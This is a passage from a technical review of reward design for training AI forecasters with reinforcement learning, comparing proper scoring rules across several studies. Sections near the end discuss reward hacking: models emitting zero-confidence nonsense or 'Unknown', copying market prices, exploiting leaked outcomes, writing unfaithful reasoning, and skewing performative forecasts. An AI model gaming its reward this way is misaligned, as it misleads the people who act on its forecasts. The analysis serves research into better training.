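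Their results also show that the quadratic reward favours a much smaller error than the algorithm learned to achieve. In the distance task, a numerical optimiser given the same quadratic objective reached a final error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The learned controller stopped 27 cm from the target, yet its total penalty was only 1.3% higher. At that distance, the position error adds about 0.0001 to the penalty per time step under the quadratic reward, compared with 0.006 under the absolute one, so the algorithm trained on the quadratic reward had almost nothing to gain from removing the error.

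The jerkiness probably has a related cause. Wang and colleagues used absolute values for the control penalties as well as for the position error. With an absolute penalty, one large jerk adds the same total as ten jerks a tenth of the size, while with a quadratic penalty it adds ten times as much as the smaller jerks combined. They did not test an absolute penalty on position together with a quadratic penalty on jerk. They kept the quadratic reward and added a penalty on accumulated error. When the penalty included only errors after the car had roughly settled, the final errors fell to 0.73 cm and 0.018 cm without large peaks. Accumulating errors from the start made training slow and sometimes prevented it from converging.

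These experiments have a fixed, known target, so the mean and the median coincide and there is no noise from random outcomes. Their lesson for forecasting applies to rewards with several terms. Suppose moving a forecast one unit closer to a known outcome lowers another term by 0.1. Under squared error, the gain from moving closer falls below 0.1 per unit once the forecast is within 0.05 units of the outcome, so the model stops there. Under absolute error, the gain is still 1 per unit, so the model moves the forecast all the way to the outcome.

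Feng and Zhang (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Model Selection for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, trained an agent to choose each hour which of ten models should predict a university campus's electricity demand. They did not compare quadratic with absolute rewards. Their first reward was based on the change in percentage error from one hour to the next, and training hardly converged. Some hours are harder to predict than others, so switching to the best model could still earn a low reward. GRPO avoids this source of noise by comparing rollouts on the same question.

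Training did converge with a reward for improvement in rank, in which switching from the fourth-best model to the best, for example, earns 3 points. The final system had an average percentage error of 5.6%, against 8.7% for the best single model. For the failed reward, Feng and Zhang show only learning curves, and the formula they print has the opposite sign, so the reward increases when the error grows. The experiment therefore gives limited evidence about percentage error as a reward. Ranks discard the size of errors, so a model that is slightly more accurate in most hours but much less accurate in a few can look better than one with a lower average error.

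### The loss that fits a value function

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also train a value function, which predicts the reward or the sum of future rewards and has its own loss. Papers that recommend Huber loss for reinforcement learning often mean this loss, not the reward. Turtel and colleagues describe a version of ReMax that uses the Brier score as the reward and fits its baseline by squared error. Fitting the baseline by Huber loss instead would not change the reward.

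If the value function serves only as a baseline, the loss used to fit it affects how noisy the policy updates are but not their expected value. Suppose a model always reports 10% for an event with a true probability of 10%. Its Brier reward is −0.01 in nine cases out of ten and −0.81 in the tenth. Fitting the baseline by squared error gives the mean, −0.09, and fitting it by absolute error gives the median, −0.01. The average squared advantage is only about 11% larger with the median.

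A learned baseline of either kind leaves in more noise than a group mean, because it predicts the reward before the outcome is known. When an unlikely event happens, every rollout's reward falls far below the learned baseline, and training discourages all of them. The group mean reflects the outcome, so eight identical reports all get an advantage of zero.

The loss matters more when an algorithm chooses actions by their estimated values. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 2. But a value function fitted by Huber loss with a threshold of 1 would estimate the second action's value at 0.11, so the agent would choose the first.

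Huber loss and reward clipping became well known in reinforcement learning after 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same algorithm on dozens of Atari games. They clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. They also limited the slope of the value loss, which amounts to Huber loss with a threshold of 1. With clipped rewards, the agent could not distinguish large gains from small ones. The same clipping in a forecaster would give every forecast with a squared error above 1 the same reward.

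## What happens when only the reward is changed

Training runs with different rewards usually differ in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the reward's effect. Turtel and colleagues (2026) kept nearly everything else fixed. They trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on the same questions with the same settings, rewarding each with a different strictly proper score: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, Beta(2,8) or Beta(8,8). Under all five, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, so with unlimited data and perfect training they should produce the same forecaster. The experiment measures how much the forecasters differ after 200 training steps.

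### Five proper scores on the same questions

The study uses 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, all about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. About 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. In the test, each model forecast every question five times, and the table pools all five forecasts. Length is the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer.

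| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

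A forecaster that reported 28.5% for every test question would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model improves on this score by about 9%, and the Brier-trained model by 19%. Training with each of the five rewards improved on the untrained model. The Brier-trained model's improvement is 0.0213, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0118 to 0.0314. The improvement from Beta(8,8) is less certain, with an interval from 0.0013 to 0.0258. These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

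Turtel and colleagues point out that the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model had the best log score. But training on a measure did not always produce the best score on it. Of the five models, the spherical-trained model came third on the spherical score, the Beta(2,8)-trained model came third on the Beta(2,8) score, and the Beta(8,8)-trained model had the worst Beta(8,8) score.

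The ranking of the models also depends on how the forecasts are pooled. With a single forecast per question, the Beta(2,8)-trained model has the best Brier score, 0.1653, and the best log score. With the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model is best on all five scores. The top four models score too closely to rank them from one run each.

Beta(8,8) is the exception. It came last among the trained models on its own score and on the Brier score under all three ways of pooling. Its weight function may explain this, because when a forecast is slightly wrong, the average push towards the true probability is the size of the error times the weight at that probability.

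| Reward | Weight at 5% | Weight at 25% | Weight at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 21.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Brier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spherical | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Under Beta(8,8), a forecast near 5% gets almost no correction. Most events in this dataset did not happen, so many questions probably have low true probabilities, and the model learned very little from those questions. That would explain why its calibration error is barely better than the untrained model's. Its poor result on the score it was trained on suggests it also learned less about using the evidence, since it had fewer useful examples.

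### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Suppose half of all events have a probability of 10% and the other half 50%. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart and reports the true probabilities has an average Brier score of 0.17. One who can't tell them apart and always reports 30% scores 0.21, so the missing information worsens the score by 0.04. A forecaster who has the information but a bias, always reporting probabilities 10 percentage points too high, scores 0.18. So does one whose forecasts are noisy, at random 10 points too high or too low. Averaging many forecasts of the same event would remove the noise but leave the bias.

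Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues turned this idea into a statistical model in 2021, and both men also worked on the five-score study. In their model, an event happens if a hidden quantity $Z^*$ is above zero. The forecaster sees a signal $Z$ related to it:

$$Z^*\sim N(\mu^*,1),\qquad Z\sim N(\mu^*+\mu,\;\gamma+\delta),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)=\gamma.$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias, which shifts every signal in the same direction. The information $\gamma$ runs from 0, where the signal is useless, to 1, where it can reveal the outcome. The noise $\delta$ is variation in the signal unrelated to the outcome. The forecaster turns the signal into a probability as if there were no bias or noise, so both make the forecasts worse.

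Turtel and colleagues fitted this statistical model to the forecasts to estimate how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, as estimated by the statistical model. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
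| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the estimated improvement under every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so they seem to have learned that most of these events don't happen. On a set of questions where more events happen, the gain from lower bias could shrink or disappear.

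The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same total, about 10%, but the Brier-trained model gained more from information and the log-trained model gained more from lower noise. These estimates come from a model that assumes normal distributions. Their totals differ from the measured improvements by one to two percentage points, which is as large as some of the differences between rewards.

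### The same comparison with three runs each

Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the log and Brier rewards using three random seeds, which change the parts of a run left to chance, such as which rollouts the model samples.

| Reward | Brier scores of the three runs | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.043 |
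| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.066 |

When only the reward differs, the log-trained models have the slightly better mean Brier score, the reverse of the main comparison. The gap of 0.0011 is much smaller than the spread among runs with the same reward, and the best and worst of the six runs both used the Brier reward. The Brier-trained model's advantage in ranking events also disappears, with a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.7395 for both rewards. These results give a team that cares only about the Brier score no reason to prefer either reward.

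The evidence on the log score is a little stronger. All three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained models, although the closest pair differ by only 0.0011. If the reward made no difference, every model in one set would beat every model in the other about one time in ten.

The difference in information and noise persisted. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained models gained 2.5% from better information and lost 2.3% to noise and 1.2% to bias. The extra noise may have offset the benefit of better information for ranking events, which would explain why the two groups ranked them equally well. Under the fitted model, each of the three differences has a probability above 99.9%, but that figure applies only to these six models, and three runs per reward are too few to be as confident about the next run.

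Turtel and colleagues suggest that these profiles could guide the choice of reward. A noisy forecaster with good information might suit a user who averages many forecasts, and a less noisy one might suit a user who acts on each forecast separately. The main comparison is consistent with this, because taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's score more (from 0.1648 to 0.1610) than the log-trained model's (from 0.1653 to 0.1627). But in the repeated runs, Turtel and colleagues averaged each model's five forecasts before estimating the noise, and the Brier-trained models were still noisier. Some of the noise must therefore come from how a model responds to a particular question, and sampling the same model again won't remove it. Combining models trained with different rewards might remove it, and the researchers propose this as future work.

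### What the shared settings leave unequal

Using the same settings for every reward means that only the reward differs, but those settings may suit one reward better than another. Turtel and colleagues chose one learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$, from the range recommended for their training software. The log score pushes a forecast of 25% more than two and a half times as hard as the Brier score does, and a forecast of 5% more than ten times as hard. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients, which cancels a constant difference in strength but not one that changes with the probability. Tuning the learning rate separately for each reward could change their ranking again.

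The models also wrote answers of very different lengths. Answers under Beta(8,8) were more than seven times as long as those under the spherical score, so the runs used unequal amounts of computation although they had the same number of steps and rollouts. Length could also explain part of the information result, because the two models with the longest answers, trained on Beta(8,8) and Brier, have the two largest gains in information. Turtel and colleagues do not give the lengths for the repeated runs. The Brier reward may directly improve the use of evidence, or it may only lengthen the reasoning, which then helps. An experiment with the same length limit for every reward, low enough to take effect, could separate the two explanations.

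Clipping the reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 made the log reward milder than the true log score by limiting the worst possible reward to about −6.9. Turtel and colleagues note that this weakens the penalty for overconfidence about rare events, but the reward keeps most of the log score's extra weight on low probabilities.

A larger limitation is that the test can hardly detect differences in forecasts of rare events, where the log and Brier scores disagree most. If 100 of the test events had a true probability of 1%, only one would happen on average. A model that reported 0.1% for all of them would have a better log score than a model that reported 1% if none happened, and a worse score if one did. The calibration error is no more informative, because all forecasts below 10% fall in the same bin. The near-tie between log and Brier would mean little for a forecaster of rare disasters unless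 it held on a much larger test set.

### Correctness with and without a score for the probabilities

Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison with a model that forecasts the relative speed of graphics-processor programs in eight bins. They trained gpt-oss-20b with only a reward for correct answers, with that reward plus one minus the Brier score, and with that reward plus one minus the CRPS.

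The forecasts are meant to save time in a search for fast programs. Measuring a program takes 20 seconds to two and a half minutes on average, depending on the programming language, so a search could rank candidates by their expected speed and measure only the most promising. Khan and colleagues therefore report the speed of the fastest program each search measures, as a percentage of the fastest candidate's speed, averaged over searches that measure between 1% and 50% of the candidates. They tested the models on 480 programs for six tasks.

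| Reward | Speedup recovered | Calibration error | Average error of predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correctness | 81.6% | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correctness and CRPS | 81.8% | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correctness and Brier | 84.9% | 0.335 | 0.773 |

The last column is the gap between the predicted and measured speedup. For example, the error is 0.5 if the forecaster predicts that a program will run at 2 times the reference speed and it runs at 1.5 times.

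The improvement in calibration from the Brier term is about ten times the standard deviation across three repeated tests of the untrained model, so it is probably not due to sampling luck. The 2.1-point gain in recovered speedup is much weaker evidence, because that figure varied by 3.9 points across the same repeats. The results also cover only one trained model per reward. Even the best model has a calibration error of 0.335, so its stated confidence is still a poor guide. Part of that error may come from the makeup of the test set. Khan and colleagues filled all eight bins about equally, while the training programs came from ordinary searches, so a model could have learned frequencies that were correct for the training programs but not for the test set.

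After training on correctness alone, high stated confidence was no longer a good sign that a forecast was close, even though the calibration error had improved slightly. Khan and colleagues checked whether error falls as stated confidence rises, using a measure that is 0 if error always falls and 1 if it always rises. The untrained model scored 0.22. Training on correctness alone raised the score to 0.52, while training on correctness with the Brier term lowered it to 0.05.

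Khan and colleagues expected the CRPS to help more than the Brier score because the bins have an order, and they call the opposite result unexpected. The reason may be that their CRPS term penalises overconfidence more weakly. Suppose the true probabilities for three neighbouring bins are 25%, 50% and 25%. Compared with a model that reports these probabilities, a model that puts 100% on the middle bin loses 0.19 on average under their Brier term but only 0.018 under their CRPS term, because the CRPS averages over seven boundaries between bins and the overconfident forecast is wrong at only two of them. Both models get the same reward for correctness. The CRPS term therefore penalises this kind of overconfidence about a tenth as much, and the model trained with it ended up close to the one trained on correctness alone. A fair comparison would scale up the CRPS term until the two penalties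 were similar in size.

All three rewards made the predicted speedup less accurate. Khan and colleagues explain that this measure of accuracy uses only the most likely bin. The correctness reward trains the model to find that bin, but the average absolute error is lowest at the median, so a model can get better at finding the most likely bin while its average absolute error increases.

The researchers also used the Brier-trained model in a real search. This search proposed four times as many candidates as an ordinary search but measured only the quarter that the model ranked highest, so both made the same number of measurements. It found a faster program than the ordinary search on three of the six tasks and one of about the same speed on a fourth. The ordinary search did better on the other two, by about 5% and 7%. These results modestly support using such a forecaster, but they are not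 evidence about the choice of reward, because the researchers did not test the other trained models this way.

### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

A model can give a probability to each of eight bins, but it can't list every possible answer to a question such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. It can instead give one answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The reward then has to train the model both to choose an answer and to state its confidence. A proper score for the confidence alone trains the model badly at choosing answers.

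Suppose an answer is right with probability $a$ and the model states a confidence of $q$. The average negative Brier score is highest when $q=a$, where it equals $-a(1-a)$. This is −0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model can therefore earn a perfect reward on every question by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero.

Adding 1 for a correct answer fixes this. The average reward with honest confidence becomes

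$$a-a(1-a)=a^2,$$

which rises with $a$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove this result and use it as the basis of a training method. They also show that the log score can't simply replace the Brier score. The table gives the average reward when the confidence is honest.

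| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest answer has a higher expected reward than deliberate nonsense only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Among answers with less than a 27% chance of being right, those more likely to be right have a lower expected reward.

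The problem lies in the size of the correctness reward. If $S(a,1)$ and $S(a,0)$ are the confidence scores for a right and a wrong answer, the average reward with honest confidence changes with $a$ at the rate

$$\lambda+S(a,1)-S(a,0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the reward for being correct. This has to stay positive, or at least never turn negative, for the likelier answer to win. For the negative Brier score, the difference $S(a,1)-S(a,0)$ is $2a-1$, which never falls below −1, so $\lambda=1$ is just enough. For the log score, the difference is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which has no lower limit as $a$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough. Clipping the confidence at 0.001 sets a limit of about −6.9, and a correctness reward of 7 would then work.

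A designer can also choose a smaller correctness reward deliberately. With the Brier score and a reward of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, an honest answer has a higher expected reward than nonsense given with zero confidence only when $a$, its chance of being right, is above $1-\lambda$. The designer could set $\lambda$ to 0.6 to have the model decline to answer when that chance is below 40%, provided that users recognise a zero-confidence answer as a refusal.

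### Evidence from question answering

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where a correct answer requires facts from two paragraphs. To make the answer uncertain in many cases, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained a second set of models on mathematics problems.

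| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Adding the confidence term to the reward greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained only on correctness had a Brier score and a calibration error both equal to its error rate of 37%, which is what a model gets if it states 100% confidence in every answer. Its reward did not depend on the stated confidence, so training did not discourage this.

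Much of the improvement could come from learning the right average level of confidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence every time would have a Brier score of 0.235 on HotpotQA, slightly worse than the combined reward's 0.21. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.69.

Damani and colleagues also compared their combined reward with a second language model trained only to judge the first one's answers. On HotpotQA, the combined reward did slightly better. On mathematics, the second model was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67) and had a lower Brier score, 0.15. The combined reward did better on unfamiliar tasks in both cases and needs only one model.

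The instructions for the two main versions also differed, in that only the model with the combined reward had to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the effect of this discussion separately on HotpotQA. Asking the correctness-trained model for it lowered that model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the combined-reward model's answers raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the difference in calibration error.

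Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration may lead larger models to deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence. The algebra supports the warning, but they do not report how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from a forecasting experiment in which the reward already included correctness.

### Why a forecaster learned to answer "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, to answer open-ended questions about the news. They compared three rewards on the full training set. They call one "only Brier score", but their version of the Brier score is $1-(q-1)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is the same as the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, and it averages $a^2$. Chandak and colleagues' own reward adds another 1 for a correct answer, so it averages $a+a^2$.

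The model trained on correctness alone scored below zero on the Brier measure used by Damani and colleagues, which is worse than it would have scored by always stating zero confidence. Their reward improved both calibration and accuracy, but the model trained on it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding the extra correctness term reduced this to about 4% and raised accuracy further.

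In theory, the model should never prefer "Unknown", because even an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more than zero on average. But it earns only 0.0025, compared with 0.0525 when the extra term is included. Chandak and colleagues argue that such a weak signal discourages the model from exploring answers to hard questions.

Overconfidence can make guessing worse than useless. If the confidence is not honest, the average reward of Damani and colleagues is

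$$a^2-(q-a)^2=q(2a-q),$$

which is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance. A model that states 20% for an answer with a 5% chance loses 0.02 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Language models often start out overconfident, so training may teach the model to stop guessing before it learns to state low confidence. With the extra term, the same overconfident guess earns +0.03, and the model keeps guessing while its confidence improves. The extra term does not distort the confidence, because it doesn't depend on the number the model states.

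The evidence for the extra term comes from a validation set of 207 questions. An accuracy of 30% measured once on each question would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between the rewards could be chance. Chandak and colleagues are also inconsistent about calibration, reporting equal Brier scores for the two rewards in one sentence and a better score for their own in another. The clearest result is the drop in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4%, which is far too large to be sampling error. A list of low-confidence guesses is useful to an analyst looking for possibilities, but a reader who ignores the stated confidence would be better off with "Unknown".

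For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score without an extra term. The model reports the probability of the event itself and doesn't choose a separate answer, so it can't earn a perfect score by choosing a wrong one.

Adding a Brier term to a correctness reward improved calibration both in these experiments and in those of Khan and colleagues. This supports the main finding of Damani and colleagues, although the models and tasks differ, so these are not exact replications. *UCPO*, a more critical paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that existing methods with rewards for uncertainty still suffer from overconfidence and reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). Its method normalises certain and uncertain rollouts separately and adjusts the reward for uncertainty to the difficulty of the question and the model's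 progress. It improved reliability and calibration on mathematics and general tasks. Forecasting would be a harder test, because outcomes are random. If the normalisation divides by the spread of the rewards, it could shift the stated confidence away from the true probability, as standard GRPO does.

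## When a good score is not the goal

People want accurate forecasts because accuracy usually helps them decide well. A reward for accuracy is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits that wording to Marilyn Strathern and cites the example of an agent that learned to get high scores in a racing game without finishing the course.

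Researchers call this reward hacking. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it formally in 2022. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates their definition, calling a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true goal. The paper points out that a designer who knows a proxy is hackable cannot tell from that alone whether the trained policy will be harmful or still useful.

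Most research on reward hacking concerns learned judges, such as models trained on human ratings. A bad output that the judge overrates may earn more than the best honest text. A proper score against real outcomes is a much better proxy, because the forecaster's wording can't change whether a flood happened, and reporting the true probability earns the highest expected reward. That report is also best for everyone who acts on the forecast, whatever their threshold for acting, as long as the forecast does not change the event.

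But this guarantee covers only the ideal report. Trained models fall short of that ideal, and a score can rank the less useful of two imperfect models higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that a reward can slow training even when the best output gets the highest reward. If a poor output gets more reward than the model's current average but less than the best output, the model can stall near the poor one. The forecaster that kept answering "Unknown" with almost no confidence resembles this case, since overconfident guesses got less reward than that useless answer.

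### Decisions that turn on a small probability

Suppose a coastal town evacuates whenever the forecast chance of a dangerous flood is at least 2%, because an evacuation costs 2% of what a flood would cost if everyone stayed. Out of 100 storms, 80 have a true flood probability of 0.5%, 10 have 5% and 10 have 50%. Model A does not distinguish the 0.5% storms from the 5% storms and forecasts 1% for both, but its forecast for the 50% storms is correct. Model B forecasts the two low probabilities correctly but gives 60% for the 50% storms. The penalties in the table are the average losses from not forecasting the true probability.

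| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty | 0.00018 | 0.00100 |
| Log penalty | 0.0054 | 0.0020 |
| Storms with the wrong decision | 10 | 0 |

Model A gets the better Brier score and is perfectly calibrated. Yet a town that trusts it stays put in all ten of the storms that have a 5% chance of causing a flood. Those storms cause half a flood on average, while evacuating for all ten would have cost a fifth as much as one flood. Model B gets the better log score, because the log score gives more weight to errors at low probabilities.

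The Brier score counts the mistake that matters to the town but gives it far too little weight. This would be a misweighting error in a classification by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites.

### Profit, and the value of copying a price

To make money on average in a prediction market, a forecaster has to be on the same side of the price as the true probability. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true probability is 55%. Someone who forecasts 90% buys the share and gains 5 cents on average before fees. Someone who forecasts 49% bets against the event and loses 5 cents on average, even though the Brier penalty is only 0.0036 for the 49% forecast and 0.1225 for the 90% forecast. This assumes that all bets are the same size, because a bettor who staked more when the forecast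 was further from the price would soon lose heavily with the 90% forecast.

Turtel and colleagues ran a 2025 simulation in which a trader placed equal bets and paid the last quoted price plus one cent for fees. Their ReMax ensemble earned $52, GRPO without standardisation earned $54, OpenAI's o1 earned $39, and even the untrained model made a profit.

A model that copied the market price would have had the best Brier score in the study and lost money. When a forecast equals the price, the simulation picks a side at random, so this model would have paid a cent per question for nothing, or about $12.65 over the 1,265 test questions. The other models' profits are less certain, because the simulation assumes that a trader can always buy at the last quoted price, which may not hold for larger orders. Xu and colleagues report that the M6 financial forecasting contest also highlighted the difference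 between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

A model can learn to copy the market price because of its reward or its inputs. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat those prices. They also describe a rule from a 2024 study by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the price, on the side of the actual outcome. With a price of 60%, forecasts from 60% to 75% were correct if the event happened, and forecasts from 45% to 60% were correct if it did not. If the end points count, a forecast of exactly 60% is always correct. Using this rule as the reward in reinforcement learning would teach the model to copy the price.

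A proper score against outcomes rewards a model for improving on the market price, but the signal is weak. If the price is 55% and the true probability is 50%, reporting the truth lowers the average Brier score by 0.0025. On a single question, chance shifts the difference between the two scores by about 0.05 either way, so the average gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,600 such questions. Subtracting the market's Brier loss from the model's does not strengthen the signal in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels the market's loss.

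### Scores earned by leaked outcomes

Leaked outcomes also let a model score well without forecasting. If an article in the prompt reports the result, the correct probability given that article is 0 or 1, and a proper score rewards the model for giving that probability. Switching to another proper score does not help, because the problem is the leaked information in the prompt.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a trainer collects resolved questions in June, including some that ask whether an event will happen before December. Those questions can have resolved only if the event has already happened or been ruled out. If most resolved "yes", a model can earn a high reward by answering "yes" whenever the deadline is far away.

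A modest amount of leakage can look like real progress. If a tenth of the test questions revealed their answers and were otherwise of average difficulty, a Brier score of 0.192 would fall to 0.173. That drop is almost as large as the improvement Turtel's team got from training. Lee and colleagues recount that in 2024 several reports claimed language models were close to the best human forecasters. Later analyses of these reports found samples that were too small, events that predated the end of the models' training data, and search results that contained later documents.

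Live training, as in Han and colleagues' system, avoids leaked outcomes but can't use older events, which are far more numerous. Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that models don't remember well, such as which of two research ideas did better on a benchmark. In a study they cite, existing agents were right about half the time on such pairs. A model trained on 7,000 pairs was right on 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its knowledge cut-off. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether this helps with forecasting in general.

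Another proposal is to write fictional news articles in which the event turns out the other way, so that a model has to read the articles instead of relying on memory. To keep the frequencies realistic, the trainer would choose between the real and fictional endings according to a model's estimate of the event's probability. But if that estimate is wrong, the invented outcomes will reproduce the error, and the forecaster will learn it.

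### Contests and rank

A prize for the best score gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even if the score is proper. Suppose ten people forecast one event with a true probability of 70%, and the lowest Brier score wins. If all ten report 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize on average. If one reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The others have the same incentive to go a little higher, so the reports climb towards 100%.

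In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), Jens Witkowski and colleagues propose solving this problem with a lottery for each event. The lottery awards one point, and a better score on the event raises a contestant's chance of getting it. The contestant with the most points wins. If the events are independent, contestants have the best chance of winning when they report honestly.

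Rollouts in a group can face the same incentive. If a trainer rewarded only the best rollout in a large group, about 70% of the rollouts would end up reporting 100% for this event and the rest 0%. With that split, every rollout has an equal chance of winning, and a report of 70% never wins. A reward for rank would push all of them to 100%, as standardisation does in groups of two.

### Reasoning that happens to fit the outcome

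Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting has an unusually simple reward structure. Any argument for "yes" is rewarded when the event happens, whereas a wrong argument in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer. Suppose the true probability is 60%. One rollout weighs the evidence well and reports 60%, while another misreads an article and reports 90%. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.01, so the update reinforces all of the mistaken reasoning. If it does not happen, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.81. The careful rollout scores 0.09 higher on average, but it scores lower than the other 60% of the time.

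A proper score therefore discourages bad reasoning that leads to bad probabilities, provided there are enough similar questions. Lee and colleagues worry that similar questions are rare, as with presidential elections. A proper score also can't discourage bad reasoning that reaches a good probability. Such reasoning may do no harm until the model is given a question where it leads to a bad one.

A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its probability. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", which is not a reason for certainty. Xu and colleagues note that even coherent reasoning may be unfaithful, because an agent can reach a conclusion that its earlier steps do not support. This is hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome when the model writes its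 reasoning.

### When the forecast changes the event

Proper scoring relies on the assumption that the forecast does not affect the outcome. But a published forecast of a bank run can make customers withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can make drivers change routes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what a forecaster gains from such influence.

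Suppose that publishing a probability $p$ for an event makes its probability $0.3+0.5p$. Only one report is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the probability it produces: $p=0.6$. The average Brier score is the squared error in the probability plus the variance of the outcome:

$$(0.5p-0.3)^2+(0.3+0.5p)(0.7-0.5p)=0.3-0.1p.$$

The loss falls as the report rises, so the best report is 1.

| Report | Resulting probability | Average Brier score | Average log score |
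|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.673 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.22 | −0.638 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

Raising the report from 0.6 to 1 puts it 0.2 above the event's probability, which adds 0.04 to the expected squared error. But it also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the variance by more, from 0.24 to 0.16. The log score rules out a report of 1, but its best report is still about 0.82, which gives the event a probability of 0.71.

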